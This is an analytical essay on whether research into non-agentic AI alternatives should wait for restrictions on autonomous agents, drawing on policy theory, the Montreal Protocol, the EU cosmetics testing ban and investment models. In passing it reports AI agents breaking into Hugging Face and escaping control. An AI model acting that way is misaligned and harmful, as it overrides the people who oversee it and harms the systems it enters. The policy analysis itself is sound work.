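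Such events change what people discuss more often than they change the law. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most of them alter which issues dominate debate in their field. But a later review of the research, *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), reports that many disasters fail to mobilise people enough to make governments explore new action. Opportunities to change policy seldom follow a single event and tend to come after people have experienced the same problem repeatedly.

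The Exxon Valdez oil spill of March 1989 ended a deadlock in Congress over oil-spill bills that had lasted since the 1970s. The Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months later, in August 1990. Congress passed a new aviation security law within ten weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. School shootings in the United States, by contrast, attract enormous attention but seldom change policy. DeLeo and colleagues explain that on bitterly contested issues, each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem and its own solution.

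The response to an incident also depends on who is already working on the problem. After earthquakes, engineers and earth scientists who had long wanted safer buildings could press Congress for them. No comparable group existed for hurricanes, and the debate that followed them was mostly about relief. DeLeo and colleagues note that many policies that follow a disaster do little more than give extra money to existing institutions and programmes. This suggests that a modest organisation may gain more from an incident than a good idea that has no organisation.

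The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 fits most of Birkland's definition. It was sudden, it suggested that worse could follow, and officials and the public learned of OpenAI's part in it at the same time, when the company disclosed it later that month. But it harmed companies more than the public, and AI policy in the United States is already contested. This research suggests that the incident would change what politicians discussed but would not quickly produce a law.

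### July to December 2026

In late November the lawyer Jonathan Tam described the federal approach as still largely voluntary, and none of the bipartisan bills for mandatory rules had passed. Several bills and drafts were circulating by 4 December, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), but lawmakers hadn't agreed on which ideas to include.

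The table gives the main events, along with a date by which someone had already drafted the central idea of each measure.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Central idea existed by | Does it mention non-agentic AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | | |
| 16 September | Canada and Germany commit up to C$300 million to LawZero | February 2025, when Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI | Yes, the money is for building it |
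| 23 September | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar unveil the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | March 2023 for a pause (an open letter that Bengio signed); October 2024 for a ban on superintelligence (a plan by the campaign group ControlAI) | Not in the sponsors' summary or press release |
| 29 September | President Trump and the heads of six technology companies sign a voluntary accord on internal and external safety auditors | July 2023, when companies made voluntary promises about safety testing to the Biden White House | Not in Associated Press' account |
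| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress | | |
| 4 December | Congress has proposals for safety standards, independent evaluation, incident reporting and a "kill switch", but no agreement | September 2023 for testing and incident reports (a Senate framework); February 2024 for a shutdown requirement (a California bill) | Not among the leading proposals |

Each measure's central idea was at least 17 months old when the agents broke into Hugging Face. This fits Kingdon's theory but supports it only weakly, because by 2026 almost any idea about AI policy had a forerunner. The stronger evidence is that politicians used existing texts when they wanted to act quickly. Early in September, ten House members from both parties cited the escapes of autonomous agents and asked their leaders to speed up pending AI bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence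 Act*.

A dispute over chip exports is a clearer example. At the end of October, a scandal broke over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that within about a month, lawmakers were circulating language from four existing chip export bills, hoping to attach it to the annual defence bill. Both parties' House leaders supported adding chip restrictions. One of the four bills, the Chip Security Act, dated from May 2025. The scandal increased support for ideas that already had sponsors and legal text, and the defence bill gave them a quick route to a vote.

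Legislators can also add newer ideas to existing bills. Representative Lori Trahan reworked the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI, in November. According to Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, she added disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new ones. Someone with a clause on non-agentic AI could presumably have offered it to her then, months after the break-in.

Nobody seems to have done so. It is hard to say whether a working alternative would have changed that. Politicians may have ignored non-agentic AI because there was no large system to show them, in which case earlier research would have helped. Or they may have thought only about how to stop dangerous systems, not about what companies would use instead. Scientist AI had been public for well over a year, so politicians could at least have asked for research on it. Few did, which suggests the lack of a finished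 system wasn't the only obstacle.

### The C$300 million for LawZero

The commitment to LawZero is the only measure in the table about non-agentic AI, and both sides of the argument can cite it. It was made about two months after the break-in, when no government had yet restricted agents. Someone who favours deferral would predict that large sums appear once an incident has made the research look valuable. The argument for deferral only requires the money to come after a restriction, and here it came even earlier.

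Canada and Germany gave the money to LawZero, which had existed for 15 months and had just published its safety case. Philanthropists had paid for that work, and LawZero (2026) lists the Gates Foundation, Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and Nvidia among its backers. The new money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computers in Canada. If LawZero had not existed in September 2026, two governments wanting to fund non-agentic AI would first have had to find someone to run the programme and decide what it should try.

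Governments can commit money before an organisation exists. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce that had no chair, and it appointed one in June. But the taskforce mainly needed people to evaluate models that companies had already built, and AI companies and universities employed plenty of people with the right skills. A new organisation for non-agentic AI would have had to recruit from a far smaller field and start on an unproven method.

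It is also doubtful that the break-in caused the commitment. In its announcement, LawZero mentions recent incidents in which AI systems crossed safety boundaries, and Bengio refers to "recent events". The three ministers it quotes mention no incident. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, talks about sovereignty and Canadian values, and his colleague Mélanie Joly about industry and jobs. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, comes closest when he calls Scientist AI an alternative to "potentially uncontrollable autonomous AI agents", but he too emphasises technological sovereignty.

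American politicians were much more explicit about responding to AI incidents. Sanders's office said his bill was necessary because of incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. (MeriTalk dates the bill to 3 September, apparently an error for 23 September.) If Canada and Germany had been responding mainly to the break-in, their ministers would probably have said so too.

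The timing supports the same conclusion. In April, three months before the break-in, Bengio forecast hundreds of millions from governments. Two governments would also find it hard to agree on a sum this large in two months. Most likely they were already discussing it, and the incidents made it easier to approve or announce. If so, the commitment is weaker support for the deferral objection, which needs an incident to produce money quickly, and stronger evidence that early work attracts funding.

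Cairney and Zahariadis observe that people often develop a solution for one problem and then offer it for another. LawZero designed Scientist AI to be safe, and Canada and Germany seem to have bought it partly to depend less on foreign AI companies. A funder waiting for an incident with agents would not have been looking for that opportunity. But governments that want their own AI industry may keep funding non-agentic AI whatever happens to agents. A private funder who values non-agentic AI only as a hedge would then have less to fund.

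### Being late for one window

Attention to AI incidents has returned often enough that one missed opportunity to act on it may not be the last. Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents after the one at Hugging Face, and OpenAI had another in September. If repeated experience creates opportunities for policy change, as DeLeo and colleagues report, the next opportunity may be greater than the last. An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

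A new Congress sits in January 2027, and Cairney and Zahariadis explain that a change in the balance of power is sometimes the only thing that gives politicians a motive to act. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to examine the causes of future incidents and advise Congress on how to respond. The caucus would be an obvious place to take a proposal that missed the 2026 debate. Lau and colleagues think states may act sooner than Congress, and Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November.

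A binding federal restriction may still have to wait, because President Trump opposes anything that might hold the industry back. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber (290 and 67 votes if everyone votes), so the Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Even without a veto, they would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. Some Republicans support slowing AI down, but a better opportunity may come when the next president takes office in January 2029. The Los Angeles Times reported that possible candidates were already publishing AI plans in September 2026.

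A team starting from nothing in December 2026 would have 25 months until the new administration arrives in January 2029. By the earlier guesses about lead time, it would need 21 months at an ordinary pace to develop the training method and test it on small models, so it could have results to show politicians by September 2028. A complete alternative would probably not be ready for the new administration's arrival, since it would take until December 2030, or August 2029 with ample money.

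The deferral objection holds up fairly well if Congress responds slowly to an incident, but poorly if it responds quickly. Suppose the same team waited until January 2029 to start, and an incident that month prompted Congress to act. With ample money, the team would need 16 months to reach the small-model results, so it would have them in May 2030. If Congress took 17 months to pass a law, as it did after the Exxon Valdez spill, the results would come a month before the law passed. If Congress took ten weeks, as it did after 11 September, the results would come more than a year after the law passed.

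A window for legislation is also less likely to reopen once a law has passed. The Oil Pollution Act required new oil tankers in American waters to have double hulls. In 1992 the International Maritime Organization accepted a different design, the mid-deck tanker, as an alternative. American law still required double hulls, so shipowners who traded with the United States had little reason to order the newer design. A law on agents could similarly go for years without providing for non-agentic AI if its drafters hadn't considered it. No such law had passed by early December 2026, so researchers who had nothing to offer that year had lost little in this way.

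Congress might also pause AI development first and write the lasting rules later. Phil Aroneanu, who runs Irreplaceable, a group that campaigns to halt all frontier AI development, told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress time to write good legislation. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, if the new department took 30 months to finish its rules, a well-funded team that started on the first day of the pause could have small-model results well before then. Those results would come too late for the debate over the pause but could still inform the debate over what should replace it.

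## Whether a ready substitute changes the restriction that is agreed

Legislators and companies argue over what would be lost by restricting autonomous agents, and that depends partly on what people could use instead. If a lack of alternatives makes a restriction weaker or less likely, then people who wait for one before starting research on non-agentic AI are making it less likely to arrive. The deferral objection, however, rests on the assumption that research done beforehand has no effect on whether agents are restricted.

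### A ban the regulator can afford

Bargaining leverage is the power to get better terms that comes from having a good alternative if talks fail. A tenant who has found another flat can refuse a rent increase, and a landlord who knows about the other flat will ask for less.

Suppose a regulator is negotiating with AI companies and can ban agents if the talks fail. A ban would prevent harm worth 8 but deprive the public of services worth 10, so imposing it would leave the regulator 2 worse off. The companies can work this out too, so the threat isn't credible and they have no need to offer anything.

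Now suppose a non-agentic system can supply 6 of the 10. The ban then removes services worth only 4 and leaves the regulator 8 − 4 = 4 better off, so the regulator will reject any offer worth less than 4. The companies might agree to have a checking system review every agent's actions. If the checks avoid harm worth 5 and remove services worth 1, the offer is worth 4. The regulator can accept it, and the non-agentic system has improved the deal even though it hasn't replaced any agents.

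In general, a ban is worth imposing if

harm avoided > (1 − share of services the substitute supplies) × (value of the services)

In this example, the substitute has to supply more than 20% of the services. If agents became twice as useful and the harm stayed the same, it would have to supply more than 60%. As businesses come to depend on agents, a substitute therefore has to keep improving to give the same leverage, unless the harm also grows.

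The regulator could also announce a ban that starts in a few years, and then the substitute only has to be likely enough to be ready by that date. If the chance of that is q, the ban is worth 8 − 10 + 6q on average, which is positive when q is above 1/3. An experiment that raised the regulator's estimate of q from 20% to 50% would raise the value of the ban from −0.8 to 1. Good results from small models could therefore give a regulator some leverage years before anyone finished a large system.

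This changes the sum for the hedge. The expected benefit of readiness was p × R + (1 − p) × U, where p is the probability of a restriction, and R and U are what readiness is worth with and without one. That formula holds p fixed. If readiness raises the probability from p₀ to p₁, the benefit becomes

p₀ × R + (1 − p₀) × U + (p₁ − p₀) × D

where D is how much better a restricted world is than an unrestricted one when the alternative is ready in both. With the earlier figures (p₀ = 0.2, R = 100, U = 10), the first two terms come to 28. If readiness raises the probability to 0.3 and D is 50, the total is 33. Someone who thinks a restriction would do more harm than good will give D a negative value and count the extra leverage as a cost.

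### CFCs before the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, cleaned electronics and propelled aerosol sprays. In 1974 two chemists suggested that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. In September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut the use of CFCs.

DuPont, the largest producer, had looked for substitutes long before that. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that its scientists had identified several by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive. DuPont stopped funding the work in the early 1980s, after the National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of ozone loss and the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules. Other manufacturers gave up at about the same time. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023)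 reports that they expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of a rule that would make customers pay the difference.

In those years, the United States restricted CFCs where substitutes were available. It banned them in most aerosols in 1978, when manufacturers could switch cheaply to pump sprays. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limits on other uses, including refrigeration, that had no comparable substitute, and industry blocked the proposal. This fits the bargaining example, but the outcomes may also have differed because hairspray is easier to give up than refrigeration and because the public had lost interest in ozone by 1980.

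British scientists discovered the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. DuPont's environmental manager for CFCs came to believe strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. In 1986 DuPont returned to substitutes and said it would support international limits. Producers conceded they could develop substitutes within five years, which Maxwell and Briscoe say greatly strengthened the case for a phase-out. The EPA and environmental groups wanted to end production within ten years, while DuPont preferred 20 to 30 years. The treaty required a 50% cut by 1998. DuPont supported it partly because the likely alternative was a stricter American law.

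DuPont also expected to make money from the change. CFCs no longer earned much, and DuPont projected that the substitutes would sell for five to ten times the price, with fewer competitors. But customers would pay that only if a rule kept them from buying CFCs. The bargaining example leaves this motive out. A company that expects to sell the substitute may want the restriction, and an AI company well ahead in non-agentic AI might similarly support limits on agents.

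It's harder to say whether the prospect of substitutes is why there was a treaty at all. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, emphasised luck. President Reagan unexpectedly overruled his own officials, and Britain, the main European opponent, gave up the presidency of the European Community at a convenient moment. Dugoua points out that, on this account, the treaty succeeded regardless of the state of the research.

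Substitutes seem to have had more effect on how strict the treaty became. Negotiators failed to get a full ban in 1987, but in London in 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000. By then DuPont had promised to stop making CFCs, which showed other countries that a complete phase-out was feasible. Scientists had also shown in the meantime that CFCs were causing the ozone hole, so substitutes don't fully explain the stricter treaty.

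### Research that followed the treaty

Economists use the term "induced innovation" for research that happens because a rule or a price has made its result valuable. Dugoua measured it for the Montreal Protocol by counting the American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 possible CFC substitutes. She compared these counts with those for other industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone.

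Before the treaty, the average substitute appeared in 5.4 patents a year. From 1988 to 1992, it appeared in about 21 more a year than the comparison suggests it would have without the treaty, an increase of almost 400%. For articles, the increase was over 500%. These figures count a document once for each substitute it mentions, and many documents mention several. When Dugoua counted each document only once and compared the total with a weighted mix of other chemicals, she found increases of about 135% for patents and 180% for articles. These smaller figures are a safer guide to how much the whole field grew, and they still show that it more than doubled.

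Some people suspected that companies had finished their substitutes before 1987 and kept them secret. Dugoua argues that if they had, they would have rushed to file patents as soon as governments signed the treaty, before a competitor could. She found instead that patents rose gradually, and that the effect became statistically significant in 1989.

Of the 566 firms that patented work on the substitutes after 1987, 87% had never done so before. These newcomers accounted for 43% of the patents. The Scientist's *Can Chemists Save The World From Chemists?* describes one of them, a small Florida company called Petroferm, where a chemist who had previously worked mostly for the petroleum business was leading a team developing a new solvent. DuPont's researchers had filed 20 patents on new refrigerants by the end of 1989, and the company introduced the first of these products in 1991, according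 to ACHR News.

All this is strong evidence for the deferral objection. Companies dropped the research when no rule was expected, resumed it when one was coming, and had products about four years after the treaty. Outsiders joined the work without prior training in it. If a philanthropist had paid DuPont to continue between 1981 and 1986, the substitutes might have arrived a few years earlier, but the philanthropist would have paid for work that DuPont later funded itself.

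The research had a good start, however. Chemists knew the best candidates were close relatives of CFCs with hydrogen in place of some or all of the chlorine, and had known many of these molecules for decades. One of them, HCFC-22, was already in large-scale production. Researchers still had to find cheap ways to make the others, test whether they were toxic and adapt equipment to use them. Non-agentic AI is at an earlier stage than CFC substitutes were then.

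Governments also didn't need every substitute to be ready in 1987, because companies could make the first cuts by recycling CFCs and wasting less. In March 1988 company officials still thought that alternatives for refrigeration were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reports DuPont's warning that if alternatives weren't ready in time, people might have to redesign airtight buildings to let in a breeze. So the treaty depended at most on companies and governments believing that a substitute was likely, which is the role of q in the example.

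Dugoua concludes from this that even a modest treaty makes companies do research, which lowers the cost of the next step. The 50% cut of 1987 led to innovation that helped make the full ban of 1990 affordable. She is replying to the economist Scott Barrett, who argued in 1994 that countries sign environmental treaties mainly when the costs are low, and so mostly agree to what they would have done anyway. Her estimates also cover the tighter targets of 1990 and 1992, so they don't show what the first treaty would have achieved alone.

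A restriction on agents could tighten in the same way. Governments might first bar agents from controlling power grids. Grid operators would then pay for a system that predicts faults and leaves the switching to people, and its success could make a wider restriction cheaper. This would create leverage even if nobody had funded such a system in advance as a hedge. But the first rule has to be cheap enough to pass without a substitute, and companies have to believe it will last. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so a producer couldn't escape it by selling from one of them. Companies have much less reason to invest in a substitute under a voluntary accord that they can leave.

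### The ban on animal-tested cosmetics

The European Union tried to end animal testing for cosmetics before scientists had other ways to test ingredients for safety. In 1993 it adopted a ban, due to start in 1998, on selling cosmetics whose ingredients had been tested on animals. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment on the Animal Testing Provisions in Regulation (EC) 1223/2009* (2013), no scientific assessment had suggested that alternatives would be ready by 1998. When the EU adopted the ban, its centre for validating alternatives was only a year old.

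The law required the Commission to propose postponing the ban for at least two years if scientists hadn't made enough progress on alternatives.

| Decision | Start of the marketing ban | State of the alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 1 January 1998 | None validated |
| April 1997 | 30 June 2000 | None validated |
| June 2000 | 30 June 2002 | Three validated |
| February 2003 | 11 March 2009 for most tests, 11 March 2013 for the most complex | More on the way, with no guarantee of a full set |
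| March 2013 | No further delay | Still none that could fully replace the most complex tests |

The first two postponements followed directly from the clause. The European Commission's *Directive 97/18/EC* (1997) attributed the delay to the lack of any validated alternative. The Commission's *Directive 2000/41/EC* (2000) moved the date again because three methods were too few, and stated that this postponement would be the last. Another reason for the second delay, according to *EU marketing ban* in the trade publication HBW Insight, was that it would let legislators remove a possible conflict with world trade rules.

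The European Parliament's environment committee demanded that the Commission withdraw a plan to postpone the ban beyond July 2002, according to CORDIS's *Parliament and Commission disagree on animal testing ban on cosmetics timetable*. The 2003 law allowed more time, but its 2009 deadline applied whether or not alternatives existed. The law also removed the Commission's power to grant further delays itself, so any change needed the agreement of Parliament and the member states' governments.

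When the 2009 deadline came, three kinds of test, including the one for eye irritation, still had no full replacement. The Commission later found that this had caused no major harm, though it expected some effects to appear only as companies developed new products. The tests covered by the 2013 deadline were harder to replace. Experts estimated in 2011 that a full replacement for skin allergy tests needed another seven to nine years of research, then three to six years for validation and official acceptance. They could give no date for replacing the tests for cancer and effects on reproduction.

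The European Commission let the ban take effect anyway. Among its reasons, in its *Communication on the animal testing and marketing ban* (2013), were that Parliament and the governments had made a political choice that didn't depend on alternatives, and that more delay could weaken the determination to develop them. As evidence that firm deadlines help, the Commission cites 13 new methods between 2003 and 2009, compared with six between 1998 and 2002. That is a rise from 1.2 methods a year to about 1.9, and some of the later methods must have come from research that began before 2003. The deadlines may have induced innovation here too, but the evidence is much weaker than Dugoua's.

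The ban was less disruptive than the lack of substitute tests suggests. Companies could still use results from animal tests done before the deadline, so existing products stayed on sale. About 90% of cosmetic ingredients were also used in other products, such as food or medicines, and the Commission thought companies could rely on animal tests clearly done to satisfy the laws on those products. The main loss was some new ingredients that nobody could prove safe. In the terms of the bargaining example, the services at stake were small enough for the EU to accept the ban without a substitute.

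The lack of alternatives helped to delay the ban by 11 years for most tests and 15 for the hardest, but it didn't prevent it. This outcome depended largely on the wording of the law. Under the escape clause, a lack of progress on alternatives was grounds for postponing the ban, so companies that opposed it had little reason to develop them quickly. If a law restricted agents only once an adequate alternative existed, the research would have to succeed before the restriction could start, so anyone who put off the research until then would never begin it.

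### When a substitute gives little leverage

After a serious enough accident, a government may restrict agents even if no substitute is ready. If the harm in the example were 12 instead of 8, a ban would be worth 2 without a substitute, so the threat to impose it would already be credible. A substitute that supplied 6 would still improve the terms by raising the value of the ban to 8. A ready substitute changes the chance of a restriction most when legislators would otherwise think the restriction does slightly more harm than good.

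Today's research on non-agentic AI could replace very little of what agents do. The small models that LawZero plans to train first wouldn't run a company's customer service or write its software, so they would supply almost none of the 10 in the example. Companies would point this out. In 1975, a DuPont spokesman said that industries connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed more than 200,000 people.

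A small prototype could still persuade officials that a larger system is likely. How persuasive it is depends on who makes the claim. Producers were convincing when they admitted they could replace CFCs in five years, because this went against their earlier arguments and they would have to do the work. LawZero, by contrast, has an obvious interest in saying that its method will scale. Before 1986, regulators depended heavily on the producers to tell them what was possible, but researchers outside the AI companies can give officials a second opinion, particularly if they publish experiments that other people can repeat.

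The same research could also make a ban less likely. Suppose companies use non-agentic AI as a guardrail on their agents, and the guardrail prevents 5 of the 8 units of harm but reduces services by 1. The guarded agents then do harm worth 3 and provide services worth 9. Replacing them with a substitute that provides services worth 6 would prevent the remaining 3 units of harm but lose 3 units of services, so a ban would gain nothing, and with a slightly better guardrail it would be a net loss.

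LawZero plans to build a guardrail first, so this effect may come before any leverage from a full replacement. A funder who wants less harm should welcome it, even though it makes the hedge less valuable. A working guardrail could also make a ban less likely and a guardrail requirement more likely, since a government can hardly require companies to install something that nobody has built.

### What carries over to AI

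| | CFCs | Animal-tested cosmetics | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the substitute when governments agreed the rule | Likely molecules known, with cost and safety uncertain | No validated tests in 1993 and only some by 2003 | So far, a design and a safety argument |
| What users could do in the meantime | Recycle, waste less and keep using part of the supply | Keep existing ingredients and test results | Go back to people and older software |
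| Time from agreement to the main deadline | 11 years for the first 50% cut | 16 to 20 years, after postponements | Anything from no notice to several years |
| Effect of the rule on research into the substitute | Left it legal | Left it legal | Could stop large training runs |

Companies' motives are probably the closest parallel between refrigerants and AI. AI companies already employ most of the people who could build a large predictor, just as chemical companies employed the people who could develop new refrigerants. If a lasting rule made a predictor worth selling, some of these companies would try to build one. Firms that had never worked on predictors would probably try too, as newcomers to refrigerants did after 1987.

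Users may also not adopt the substitute its developers expect them to. DuPont expected electronics manufacturers to wait for its replacement solvent, but many switched to water-based cleaning or found ways to avoid cleaning circuit boards altogether. Businesses that lost their agents might redesign their work around ordinary software and never buy a predictor. In 1990 Congress also set limits on HCFCs, a group of substitutes that DuPont had planned to use to meet up to 40% of future demand. A later AI law could restrict a large predictor in the same way. Both risks favour waiting to see what users want and what the law allows.

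A restriction on agents may not come with such long notice. CFCs did their damage gradually, so governments could give industry a decade to adapt. Europeans could also wait for new cosmetics. But a restriction that followed an accident with agents might start within weeks, and businesses would then not have time to develop a substitute, however strong their reasons to do so.

Whether the restriction also limits research on substitutes may matter most. The Montreal Protocol and the cosmetics ban left people free to work on substitutes, so money could go to experiments immediately. A law like the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would delay large training runs, so the money that new demand brings in could at first pay for little more than theory and small models.

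## A model of when to start, with worked numbers

A funder who waits for a restriction may save the whole cost of the research, but may also leave people without a substitute for agents while researchers catch up. Firms face a similar choice when they decide whether to build a factory for a market that may not grow. Economists have studied that choice for decades, and their results support arguments both for and against waiting.

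### What a firm gains by waiting

The standard book on the subject is *Investment under Uncertainty* by Dixit and Pindyck (1994). Its main idea is option value, the value of being able to decide later with better information. Waiting has option value if a firm can't recover its money after investing and could still invest next year instead.

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives a simple example. A firm can build a factory for $800 that will make one widget a year forever at no further cost. Widgets sell for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At 10% interest the expected revenue is worth $1,100 today, so building now earns $300. If the firm instead waits a year and builds only if the price rises, it earns on average

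0.5 × ($1,650 − $800) ÷ 1.1 = $386

Being able to wait is therefore worth $86. But waiting also costs the firm a year's revenue, so if the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) found that under reasonable assumptions a firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

*Wait-and-see* (Stokey, 2016) contains the closest parallel to the deferral objection. In its model, a firm that doesn't know whether a tax rule will change stops investing until it finds out, then takes up the projects it had shelved. Someone who favours deferral would treat research on non-agentic AI as one of those projects.

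The comparison has two weaknesses. The widget price moves whether or not the firm builds, so the firm can learn about it by waiting. A funder can likewise learn by waiting whether governments restrict agents, but nobody will learn whether Scientist AI works unless someone does the research. Pindyck also assumes that the firm can build its factory instantly, whereas a funder who waits for a restriction then has to wait for the research as well.

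### Why long lead times weaken the case for waiting

*Investment Lags* (1996), by Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange, adds construction time. A firm that decides to enter a market can't sell anything until some years later, and it can leave if the price has fallen. Sødal (2001), in *Entry, Exit and Scrapping Decisions with Investment Lags*, rebuilt their model and found that the reasoning was right but a technical error had made all the numerical results wrong.

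In Sødal's corrected figures, production costs 1 a year and entering the market costs another 1. If the price never fluctuated, the firm should enter when the price reaches 1.025. If the price typically moves by about 32% a year, the firm should wait until it reaches 1.586 if it can start selling at once, but only 1.112 if it must wait six years to start selling. The six-year lag removes about 85% of what uncertainty adds to the entry price.

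This is because a firm that enters early can leave and limit its loss if the price collapses, but a firm that waits has nothing to sell for six years if the price soars. Greater uncertainty makes both the falls and the rises bigger, and since the firm can avoid much of the harm from the falls, the rises can matter more. Over a wide range of Sødal's figures for the six-year lag, more uncertainty lowers the price at which the firm should enter, which reverses the usual advice.

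*Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) reports a similar result for an electricity company whose demand grows by an average of 350 megawatts a year. When a power station takes one year to build, much greater uncertainty about demand leads the company to delay its next station by about a year. When a station takes eight years, the company starts slightly earlier instead. If the company could build instantly, its only risk would be idle stations, because it could meet any surge in demand. Slow construction adds the risk of shortages, which in this example cost two and a half times as much per unit as idle capacity.

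Non-agentic AI resembles the slow power station, and a restriction on agents resembles the surge in demand. But the reversal is modest. With a six-year lag, Sødal's firm never enters at a lower price than it would if the price were certain. At the moderate uncertainty that Bar-Ilan and Strange emphasised, the lag would have to exceed 12 years for the firm to enter at a lower price. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, found that uncertainty still discourages investment when lags are short, and encourages it only up to a point when they are long. So a long lead time removes much of the reason to wait, but it rarely gives a strong reason to hurry.

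How a funder forecasts a restriction may matter more. Aid, Federico and colleagues (2014) concluded in *Explicit investment rules with time-to-build and uncertainty* that for slow projects, a mistake about the long-term trend does much more harm than a mistake about the size of fluctuations. Their rule compares the capacity a company already has built or under construction with the demand it expects when a new plant would be finished. A funder whose research takes four years should likewise ask how likely a restriction is four years from now, rather than how likely it looks this month.

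Nobody can estimate that probability well. *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty* (Delaney, 2022) considers an investor who can't settle on one set of probabilities and plans for the worst plausible case. If the lag is long and the uncertainty is great, this investor waits longer than the standard theory recommends. Whether such caution favours deferring the research depends on what counts as the worst case. For Delaney's investor, it is a project that earns little. A government might think it worse to restrict agents with no substitute ready, and the same caution would then lead it to start early.

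### The model

The following model applies these ideas to non-agentic AI. It is only illustrative, and all its numbers are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Probability that a restriction comes |
| T | Years until it comes |
| D | Years it lasts |
| L | Lead time of the alternative, in years |
| C | Cost of the whole programme |
| v | Value of a ready alternative for each year of the restriction |
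| g | Total value of the alternative if no restriction comes, mainly as a guardrail |

D is a length of time here, unlike in the earlier formula for leverage. C should include only money that the funder can't get back. Chips have a resale value and researchers can change projects, so C is smaller than the programme's budget. This matters because the usual results about lags and uncertainty can reverse when an investor can undo enough of the project (Sarkar and Zhang, 2013, *Implementation lag and the investment decision*).

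The number of years in which people can use the alternative during the restriction is

if work starts now: D − max(0, L − T)

if work waits: D − L

and neither can be less than zero. A funder who starts now pays C whatever happens, while one who waits pays it only if the restriction comes. Starting now is therefore better if

p × v × (extra usable years) > (1 − p) × (C − g)

The left side is the expected gain from having the alternative sooner. The right side is the expected waste if the restriction never comes, minus whatever the alternative is worth anyway. If g is larger than C, nothing is wasted even without a restriction, so the funder should start regardless of whether one is likely.

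The model does not include discounting, so a benefit in ten years counts the same as one today. This makes an early start look slightly better than it is. The table applies the model with a lead time of four years, a 20% chance of a restriction, and g = 0.

| Restriction lasts (D) | Comes in (T) | Usable years if work starts now | Usable years if it waits | Starting now pays if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
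| 10 years | 2 years | 8 | 6 | v is more than 2C |
| 10 years | 4 years | 10 | 6 | v is more than C |
| 6 years | 2 years | 4 | 2 | v is more than 2C |
| 1 year | 2 years | 0 | 0 | Never |
| 1 year | 4 years | 1 | 0 | v is more than 5C |

In the first row, an early start gives two extra years, so the rule is 0.2 × v × 2 > 0.8 × C, or v > 2C. If the programme costs $2 billion, the alternative has to be worth more than $4 billion for each year of the restriction, which is $10,000 a year for each of 400,000 businesses. If the alternative would also be worth half its cost when there is no restriction (g = C/2), v only has to exceed C. Discounting at 5% a year would raise the first row's threshold from 2C to about 2.4C.

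The rule needs a small correction for the last row. If a restriction lasts one year and the research takes four, it makes no sense to start once the restriction has begun, so a funder who waits never pays C. The early starter then has to recover the full cost from a 20% chance of one useful year, which requires v > 5C rather than the 4C that the rule gives. Short restrictions are therefore a poor reason to start early, even when the alternative would be ready for them. If a one-year restriction comes in two years, it ends before the alternative is ready, so starting early has no value as a hedge.

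The first and third rows have the same answer, even though the restriction lasts four years longer in one of them. Whenever the restriction lasts at least as long as the research takes, the extra usable years equal T or L, whichever is smaller. Two years of work before the restriction makes the alternative ready two years sooner, however long the restriction lasts.

A long restriction therefore supports premise 2 of the deferral objection (there is enough time) but not premise 3 (a late start loses nothing important). In the first row, starting late leaves people without an alternative in the third and fourth years of the restriction, when they would already have had one if research had started early.

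Those two years may be worth less than v, depending on why people want the alternative. A funder who mainly wants a safe way to do research after the restriction has much less reason to hurry than one who wants to keep businesses running during it.

### When a restriction changes the speed of research

In the model so far, research takes the same time before and after the restriction. But the restriction could slow research down, because researchers lose the agents that help them, or speed it up, because governments and companies provide more money.

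Suppose work takes 1.5 times as long once the restriction begins. In the first case (D = 10, T = 2), a team that starts now has two years of work left when the restriction begins. That work takes three years, which leaves 7 usable years. A team that waits needs six years, which leaves 4. The slowdown widens the gap between the teams from two years to three, and starting now is worthwhile if v is more than about 1.3C.

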